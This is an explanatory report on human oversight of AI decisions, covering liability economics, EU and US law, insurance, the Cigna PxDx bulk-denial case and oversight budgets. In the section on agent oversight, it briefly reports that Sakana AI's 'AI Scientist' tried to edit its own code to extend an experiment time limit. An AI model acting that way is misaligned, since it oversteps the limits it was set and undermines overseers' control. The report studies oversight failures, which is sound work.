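Operator liability produces the best decisions for all parties combined, because the insurer takes the claimant's loss into account. Developer liability produces too little checking when the system is fairly good and too much when it is poor. An insurer that had to pay for the harm would never refuse a claim on a poor system's advice. If the developer pays instead, the insurer is willing to refuse some claims, but it checks first to protect its reputation. If the reputational cost of a wrong refusal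 were below €2,000, an insurer under developer liability would follow every recommendation to refuse without checking.

De Chiara and colleagues also conclude that developer liability can reduce both supervision and adoption. They reason that an operator who foresees that it will not bother to check may decide not to use the AI system because it worries about its reputation. The table shows how supervision can fall, but the fall in adoption does not seem to follow from the model's formulas. If a way of using the system benefits an operator who pays for harm, it must benefit that operator at least as much when somebody else pays. At the same price and accuracy, the system therefore cannot become less attractive to operators under developer liability. Adoption could still fall if the developer raised its price to cover the damages it expected to owe.

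Operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the system. Customers in the model cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer cannot charge more for a better product. If it also pays no damages, it invests nothing. Under developer liability, with the numbers above, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer €5 per claim if the insurer does not check, but only €2 if the insurer does, so good reviewers can reduce the developer's incentive to invest and lead to a less accurate AI system.

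De Chiara and colleagues favour operator liability only where it is critical that someone checks the output. Once a system is accurate enough to go unchecked, they would make the developer liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves. Their argument depends heavily on assuming that customers cannot judge accuracy. An insurer, for example, could test a claims system on a few thousand old claims before buying it, and a supplier that expected such tests would have a reason to invest in accuracy even without liability.

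### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires oversight before any harm occurs. Organisations that use a high-risk system must appoint competent reviewers, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Breaking these rules can cost a large firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

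Articles 14 and 26 set no general minimum for catch rate, number of reviewers or time per case. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. The one numerical rule is that when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's text allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats the rule as disproportionate.

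The Act's treatment of automation bias is also limited. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to make reviewers aware of it will be hard to enforce. Awareness may achieve little, since professionals in the Commission's experiment followed the biased model despite a warning.

These duties probably won't apply to home insurers. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not mention household claims. A recruiter's screening tool or a bank's credit-scoring system is much more likely to count as high-risk.

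The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act have not started, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, shortly before most were due to apply. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the compliance burden heavier than expected.

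The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they loosened some related rules. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee a particular level of it. It also lets the Commission limit the human-oversight requirement for some regulated products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

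Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the duties for listed uses will apply to systems already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private supplier therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid large changes afterwards, possibly including changes that would make the system safer.

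### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers fully automated decisions on insurance claims. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are where automation is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

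If the burst-pipe insurer can show that automation is necessary for its contracts, Article 22 lets it refuse claims automatically as long as a handler reviews the refusal when a customer asks. This is a form of selective review in which claimants choose which decisions are checked. It costs little and uses information that the AI system may lack, since customers know what happened in their own kitchens. But it misses customers whose claims were wrongly refused and who assume the decision was correct.

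The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider reform of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article continues to apply for now.

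### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, but fewer than four months before the deadline only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People in some other member states may have to wait for its protection.

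The directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a supplier to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the duties in Article 14 apply, a high-risk system that people cannot properly oversee might be presumed defective on this ground. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Suppliers can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

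A human reviewer's mistake also does not reduce what a supplier owes the victim. If a defective diagnostic system misses a tumour and a tired doctor approves its report, the supplier owes the patient the same compensation as if no doctor had been involved, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The supplier cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract either. A hospital that develops a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so it would face the same liability.

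However, the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. A homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim has lost money, which the directive does not cover, and would have to rely on contract law.

The EU also withdrew a planned AI Liability Directive, which, according to De Chiara and colleagues, would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of harm. Victims can still sue a hospital under national law, but they may have to prove fault. The EU has therefore done more to make suppliers pay than to make hospitals pay, even though the hospital decides how much time a doctor has to check each scan. In the model, this arrangement encourages more accurate systems but can weaken supervision.

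### Sector rules in the United States

In the United States, duties to review AI output depend largely on the sector and the state. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. The agencies said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The AI Act requires competence and authority but does not mention incentives, which seem to be the hardest of the three to provide. The 2011 guidance focused mainly on testing and monitoring whole models, so it did little to ensure that anyone checked individual loan decisions.

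A 2024 California law allows health insurers to use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another competent clinician may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still automate approvals. This makes economic sense because insurers already have a reason to catch wrongful approvals, while patients bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals.

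Under Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, anyone who lost a job, a loan or insurance because of a high-risk AI system could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Appeals cost less than having a clinician review every refusal, but like Article 22 they help only people who suspect a mistake.

### What insurance does to the incentive

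A firm that might owe damages can buy liability insurance. Suppose the burst-pipe insurer buys a policy from another company to cover the €1,500 it owes each wronged claimant. Without review, 200 errors would cost that company €300,000 a year. With careful review, 80 errors would cost it €120,000. If the premium is €180,000 lower when the burst-pipe insurer reviews its claims, liability gives it the same incentive to review as before. If the premium stays the same, the burst-pipe insurer again loses €11.80 on every review.

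Most liability policies make the customer pay the first part of each loss, which preserves some of the incentive. In this example, the insurer would have to pay about two-thirds of each €1,500 itself before full review became worthwhile. Where a state fund or an indemnity pool pays the compensation, as with Britain's National Health Service, the organisation that made the error may pay very little of it. In Bauer's model, such a pool also makes a provider's promise to accept liability less informative, because breaking the promise costs the provider less.

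An insurer would have to measure the quality of review to reward it, so it faces the same difficulty as an employer who cannot see whether handlers read their files. It is easy to ask whether a person approves each decision, but the answer gives little evidence of how many errors that person catches. Results from tests with planted errors would be more informative, and a firm that already had them could use them to negotiate a lower premium.

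Some insurers keep AI risks out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss, which should give it more reason to check the AI's work. But if the loss is larger than the firm could pay, the victims go uncompensated and the firm still has little reason to check.

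In 2025, Armilla also launched a specialist policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives the customer a reason to choose a system that tests well, but the assessment covers the AI system rather than the people who check it. It is unclear whether any insurer charges less to firms whose reviewers catch more errors. Few firms have measured what share of errors their reviewers catch, so underwriters have little to base a discount on.

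### What a mandate can and cannot do

Mandates work best where competition pushes firms to drop oversight. In the earlier example of two rival insurers, each gained €0.5 million a year by abandoning its checks, but both earned less once both had stopped. A rule that forced both to check would leave both more profitable, so they should welcome it. But the rule would need enforcement. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching an insurer that has stopped checking, the fine must exceed €5 million to outweigh the gain.

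The same rule wastes money where the AI system is reliable. If the insurer's error rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, each review would lose €11.95, even with claimants' losses counted in full. A legal requirement to review all 10,000 claims would then cost the insurer and its claimants about €120,000 a year, mostly because handlers would wrongly overturn correct drafts. A law written for today's error rates may have this effect in a few years if AI systems become more reliable. Article 14 requires "commensurate" measures, which leaves room to adjust but makes it harder for a firm to know when it has done enough.

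Mandates may also lead people to treat a reviewer as proof of safety. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI system once someone is overseeing it.

This belief does more damage when the law shares it. Suppose the insurer owes claimants nothing as long as a person approved the decision, a type of exemption that lawyers call a safe harbour. The insurer can have handlers check each claim carefully for six minutes, with the usual 60% catch rate and 2% false override rate. Or they can glance at it for one minute, catching perhaps 10% of errors and overturning nothing. These are the insurer's annual costs from errors and reviews:

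| Type of review | With full liability | With the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| One-minute glance | €373,000 | €103,000 |
| Careful check | €338,000 | €218,000 |

With full liability, the insurer's costs equal the total cost to everyone, and the careful check is cheapest. With the safe harbour, the glance is cheapest for the insurer, and its records would still show that a person had approved every claim. But handlers then miss 180 of the 200 errors instead of 80, and the affected claimants get no compensation.

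European law contains weaker versions of this exemption. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a firm can try to avoid it by adding a person. European data-protection authorities say that token involvement does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Article 6* rules out this exemption for any system that profiles people. For other systems, the supplier makes the initial judgement about whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A supplier could still describe a system's drafts as preparatory work even if it expects customers to approve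 them unread.

De Chiara and colleagues consider a related rule, under which the operator is liable unless it supervised the AI system, in which case the developer pays. This gives the operator a reason to check while the developer keeps some reason to improve accuracy. They find that plain operator liability would be better in few situations, mostly where reputation has little influence on the operator. But in their model, every check has the same chance of exposing a guess. Real operators can check less thoroughly, and a court would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether a check was a careful reading or a glance.

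Lawmakers could instead make the exemption depend on results. If the insurer qualified only when its handlers caught at least 60% of planted errors, it would choose the careful check, which would cost €218,000, over a glance, which would no longer qualify and would cost €373,000. Regulators would then have to set a catch rate for each kind of business and revise it as AI systems improve.

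## Accountability, legitimacy and oversight that exists only on paper

People may want a human reviewer even when the AI system has made no error for the reviewer to catch. Suppose the burst-pipe insurer refuses a claim because the customer missed the 30-day deadline for reporting the leak. The system has applied the policy correctly, but the customer spent those 30 days in intensive care. The customer may want to know who is responsible for the refusal, hear the reasons from someone who understands them, and ask that person to waive the deadline.

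### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Nobody can fire an AI system or put it on trial, so a person or a firm has to answer for its decisions. Customers also need reasons for a decision, if only to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and an appeal achieves little unless the person hearing it can change the result. Some cases need someone who can make an exception to a rule that does not fit.

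The value-of-review formula can count such departures as mistakes. An auditor who compares decisions with the policy would record the waived deadline as a false override, because the handler paid a claim that the system had correctly refused. An insurer that pushed its false override rate towards zero might therefore discourage judgement that it wants handlers to use. It could avoid this by recording deliberate exceptions separately.

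None of these reasons requires a person to review every draft. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 claims, and one in five of the refused customers asks for a 20-minute conversation with a handler who can change the decision. At €8 for six minutes of a handler's time, the 200 conversations cost about €5,300 a year, compared with €80,000 for reviewing every claim.

Courts, hospitals and public agencies need such a person more than a retailer does. A shopper who dislikes a refund rule can go elsewhere, but a defendant cannot choose another court, nor a benefit claimant another welfare agency. A patient may be unable to judge a treatment or undo it, and cannot give informed consent without an explanation. A retailer's need is closer to that of these institutions when it accuses a customer of fraud.

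*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) also describes a conflict between rules and discretion that public officials face. They must treat everyone alike, which calls for fixed rules, and respond to individual circumstances, which calls for discretion. Agencies owe much of their legitimacy to their expertise and their ability to adapt, and an algorithm that follows preset rules cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee.

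Discretion also allows prejudice and inconsistency, so human involvement is not always an advantage. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement.

### Whether people accept the decision

Organisations often hope that a human reviewer will make people trust an AI system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the EU's AI Act relies on oversight to build trust and encourage adoption as well as to reduce risk.

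Experiments partly support this hope. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. In one of these experiments, by Min Kyung Lee (2018), participants thought algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning work and scheduling shifts, but trusted algorithms less to hire people or evaluate their performance.

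These results are only a rough guide for an insurer today. Lee compared a human decision with an algorithm's, but the insurer is choosing between software alone and software with a human check. Attitudes may also have changed as people have become used to AI.

Even if a human check increases trust, that trust may be misplaced. If patients accept DocBot's advice because a doctor oversees it, and the doctor approves it without reading it, the hospital has gained trust that it doesn't deserve. It also has less reason to improve the review, since the doctor's name is enough to reassure patients.

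### Safeguards adopted for appearance

Long before organisations used AI, sociologists studied the temptation to adopt procedures only on paper. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them and they bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. If following a procedure would disrupt daily work, the organisation keeps it on paper and carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". The organisation also avoids close inspection, which might reveal the gap.

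In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. Laws and powerful partners impose similar demands on them, their professional staff have similar training, and managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Such an audit can become a ritual that reassures outsiders but reveals little about the quality of the work.

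Green makes a related argument about AI, based on 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. Policies within each group used such similar wording that they were easier to sort, and Green notes that recent privacy laws have also followed prominent earlier ones. This looks like the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, though copied rules can still be good.

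According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies require of them. Yet under these policies, having a human reviewer is what makes an algorithm acceptable. An agency can therefore adopt a faulty system, point to the reviewer as a safeguard, and blame front-line staff when the system fails. Oversight policies thus "legitimize" systems that the agency should have repaired or rejected.

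Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

The evidence on reviewers supports part of this argument. Reviewers who catch half of all errors are a poor reason to adopt a bad system, but they still prevent a lot of harm. It is harder to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Robodebt and MiDAS, for example, went ahead without a person properly checking each case. Green's demand for evidence still seems worthwhile, because testing a review process once costs much less than running a useless one for years.

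### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with little control over a system can still take the blame for its failures. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to think a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

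A claims handler could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a careful handler reviews 70 drafts a day for 230 days a year. If 2% of the drafts are wrong and the handler catches 60% of the errors, the handler approves about 130 wrong decisions a year. The insurer could blame the handler for each one, although it chose both the system and the workload.

Tony Bader, a technology executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), points out that the signature on an approval record shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. If the AI system ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default, it had already made much of the decision before anyone clicked "approve".

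*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) would place responsibility higher up, with the person who sets the agent's rules. It gives the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The leader sets the agent's rules and values in advance, specifies when it must hand a message back, and later inspects the logs and revises the rules. Under what the paper calls "strict moral answerability", the leader must answer for any harm the agent causes, even without being at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

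On this view, the manager who decides that the insurer's system may refuse claims on its own should answer for its refusals. The manager may need to find out whether the instructions were bad, the software translated them badly, the agent did not follow them, or nobody inspected the results. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a tested procedure, but their argument shows that an organisation can have someone accountable for each decision without having someone approve each one.

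### The case against approving every action

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued in a June 2026 interview with The Register that people get worse at approving an agent's actions when they do it repeatedly. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), The Next Web's summary of the interview, quotes his prediction that they will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

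Brandwine attributes this to the "normalization of deviance". People skip a step, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. For example, a new hospital worker reacts to every alarm, but stops responding after enough false ones and eventually misses a real one. Better pay might not solve this, since Brandwine says discipline slips even when a patient's life is at stake.

Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee remains responsible for the results. Amazon also limits what agents can do, adds automated safeguards and keeps full audit trails. Brandwine reports that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding the action.

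Hembree observes that Amazon sells AI agent services and would benefit if customers stopped making agents wait for approval. Brandwine also argues from experience and analogy, without measuring how quickly approval gets worse. And the alternative could create new moral crumple zones, because an employee with 50 agents is responsible for everything they do but may have no time to read the logs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. But careless reviewers would make an unreliable agent look reliable, so an organisation should test the agent independently before it relaxes its checks.

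Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, set out what people need if they are to supervise agents properly. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test agents on routine scientific tasks. Overseers need to:

- know what the system can and cannot do
- see enough of what it is doing
- have real control over its behaviour
- be able to intervene in time

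A pause button meets none of these conditions unless the user can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh give the example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. Someone who saw only the finished result could have missed this. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when users have buttons and progress reports but too little visibility or control to act on them. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility with users, and to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works do not independently support these points.

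### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented example of oversight that allegedly existed only on paper. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal.

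Former Cigna employees said that the company's doctors signed off refusals of claims in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, whereas spending four minutes on each would take 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 60 doctors for two months.

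A proper review would have removed much of the financial benefit. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a normal review could cost.

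Appeals provided a limited safeguard, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor's decision suggests that reviewing the records does not guarantee a sensible decision.

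Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. A patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that the process is simple code-matching without algorithms or AI, that its clients keep the savings, and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors considered the diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information.

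The 94% figure does not show how carefully doctors examined the other 6%. Cigna has a stronger argument if the policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses. Comparing two codes is then clerical work to which a doctor may have little to add, but the doctor's signature mainly makes that clerical decision look medical.

The consequences have come slowly. *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported official inquiries in May 2023, and patients sued that July. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not keep this promise by letting an algorithm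 decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, if the 1.2-second allegation was true, doctors could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna broke the law. It also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that it had not used the process on their claims. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after the first report.

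### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest sign to measure. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. But an average of 1.2 seconds can also result from a sensible arrangement, such as a doctor studying one refusal in every hundred for two minutes and approving the rest unread. An organisation should therefore look at how the times vary between cases. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because they are easy to fake.

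Time targets show what managers expect. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Cigna listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a later article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some doctors complained that they could not do the work well in that time.

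The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, means little unless the organisation also knows the AI system's error rate. In the notation used earlier, a reviewer can be expected to change a share p·d + (1 − p)·f of the drafts, which is about 3.2% with a 2% error rate, a 60% catch rate and a 2% false override rate. At that rate, a handler who reviews 70 drafts a day has about a 10% chance of changing none of them on a given day, but almost no chance of changing none in a five-day week.

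But if both the error rate and the false override rate were 0.1%, the same handler would probably change nothing all week. Planted errors would then be more informative than the override rate, because a handler who normally catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row. A high override rate is not reassuring by itself, because the handler may be overturning correct drafts.

A reviewer's authority is harder to judge from a log. An organisation could ask whether reviewers can change a decision without permission, whether a change takes more work than an approval, and what happened to the last person who made many changes. Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from the system's recommendation. Reviewers also need the authority to report that a whole rule is wrong, as income averaging was in Robodebt.

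Even a diligent reviewer can find only the errors that the available evidence reveals. A handler who sees only the draft cannot tell which policy clauses it omits, however much time they have. An organisation can test whether reviewers have enough evidence by sampling known errors and checking whether the reviewer's screen showed enough information to detect each one.

Reviewers must also do the checking themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers from OpenAI's chatbot lost their jobs for using AI to do it. Their times and ratings might have looked normal, even though AI was doing the work that the company wanted from people.

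When managers oversee the system from over the loop, the insurer should check whether they read the monthly results, whether they have ever tightened a limit, and how long they took to act on a warning. Time per claim and individual overrides are irrelevant to this kind of oversight.

### Designing oversight around distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes that institutions plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government more when its constitution assumes that officials may abuse their power and gives other people the means to stop them.

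Laux derives six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. At the insurer, handlers might have to write down why they refused a large claim and requalify every year. Two people might decide the most serious cases, and a separate team might audit them. Claimants would be able to challenge decisions, and the insurer would publish how well its oversight works.

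Each of these safeguards can become a formality. An AI system can write plausible reasons on the handler's behalf, and a second reviewer may trust the first. Collective decisions also multiply the cost of each case, so they make sense only where the stakes are high.

The Cigna case is a good argument for transparency. The company's spreadsheets already recorded how many claims each doctor had refused. Some executives doubted that such quick refusals were legal, but one former official told ProPublica that the legal department had approved the idea. Regulators and lawmakers began asking questions only after reporters obtained the figures.

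## How organisations justify and size oversight budgets

Before an insurer can publish how well its oversight works, as Laux proposes, it has to pay for that oversight and measure it. A board, or a treasury in the case of a public agency, must approve the money, which it could spend on other things. The people requesting the money can make five main arguments: oversight prevents losses, satisfies the law, helps win insurance cover or customers, speeds up the approval of new AI uses, and keeps staff able to work without the AI system.

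### The arguments put to boards

Avoided losses are the most direct argument for an oversight budget, but they are easy to inflate. In the example of 10,000 claims with a 2% error rate, handlers change 316 drafts a year, correcting 120 errors and overturning 196 correct drafts. A team leader who counts every change as a €2,000 saving will report €632,000, but the true benefit before staff costs is €142,000. Good evidence would include an independent check of which changes were right and an estimate of how many errors would have been found anyway, because some wrongly refused customers would have complained and won.

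Organisations that justify oversight spending as compliance should name the legal duty, the system it covers and what would satisfy the duty. Quoting the largest possible fine is misleading. An insurer with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. But those rules probably don't cover household claims, and if the yearly chance of such a fine were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be €3,000 a year. Compliance is also a poor argument for careful work, since a reviewer who approves everything may satisfy an undemanding inspector.

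Some customers and underwriters may insist on human review. A quotation that gives the premium with and without review would be strong evidence of this, as would a tender that makes review a condition. The promise of review is worth only the extra profit it is expected to bring, though sales staff may be tempted to count the whole contract. Suppose an insurer would earn €10,000 a year on a landlord's €200,000 in annual premiums. If promising human review raises its chance of winning the contract from 40% to 60%, the promise is worth €2,000 a year.

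One argument for funding oversight is that a firm with reviewers, logs and tests already in place can approve its next AI system sooner. IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), which the privacy association wrote with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, predicts that good frameworks will let companies move faster. Slater-Robins (2026), in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, quotes an analyst who thinks the biggest governance cost in many enterprises has been adding controls to systems built without them. The article also warns that manual governance can become a bottleneck.

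Survey evidence mostly suggests that oversight delays projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a OneTrust survey said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative. OneTrust sells governance software, and a firm with fifty projects counts towards the 96% even if only one was slowed or complicated. An organisation could check the effect on its own projects by comparing the time from proposal to launch before and after it set up its oversight process, including abandoned proposals. An earlier launch usually brings a benefit forward without permanently increasing it. If a new system saves €600,000 a year, launching it two months sooner is worth a one-off €100,000.

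Finally, reviewers may be able to take over if the system fails, but probably only if they have been checking its work. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that, when people get correct feedback, an assistant's reliability affects what they retain only by changing how often they check it. An assistant that is always right may therefore teach people less than one they know makes mistakes. The paper offers a simulation and a plan for an experiment, which are not yet strong evidence. A timed exercise in which handlers settle claims without the system would be better evidence that they can take over. A budget that counts every reviewer as a trained substitute, including those who just click "approve", exaggerates this benefit.

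A budget request can also count the same money twice by listing both the avoided damages and a lower liability premium. If the insurer has a liability policy that pays for wrongful refusals, preventing one saves the policy's underwriter money, and the insurer gains only through the lower premium.

### What the EU expected oversight to cost

The best-known official estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission. It puts the cost of meeting the human-oversight requirement at €7,764 for a system worth €170,000, or about 4.6% of its value.

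| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a data scientist's working year | €6,400 |
| Extra software | €500 |
| 27 hours of staff time for hiring, software upgrades and training, at €32 an hour | €864 |
| Total | €7,764 |

The researchers built most of their estimates of these costs from standard tables of how long administrative tasks take, then asked businesses to comment. They did not observe the costs in a real firm. They acknowledged that human oversight did not fit the tables well, because they didn't know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. They finished the study in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and three years before the EU adopted the Act.

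The €32 wage is the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at a workshop said it was too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it, arguing that those experts worked in richer economies. The largest item, €6,400, also seems to depend on this wage, since it equals exactly 200 hours at €32. Doubling the wage throughout would raise the total to €15,028.

The estimate also leaves out most of the reviewing, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning a budget. Two hundred hours of a data scientist's time might be enough to monitor a system, but the insurer needs 1,000 hours to check 10,000 claims for six minutes each. In its proposal for the Act, the European Commission treated the time users spend on oversight each year as a separate cost.

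Renda and colleagues also estimated that certification by an outside body would cost €23,000: €4,800 for 150 hours of paperwork at the supplier and €18,200 for about 50 hours of outside review, testing and audit. They took the 150 hours from an earlier estimate of the time needed to document a laptop. A supplier allowed to assess its own system would avoid most of the cost, and one whose product already goes through another examination would pay about €16,800. For comparison, French and Dutch security certificates for IT products cost between €25,000 and €40,000.

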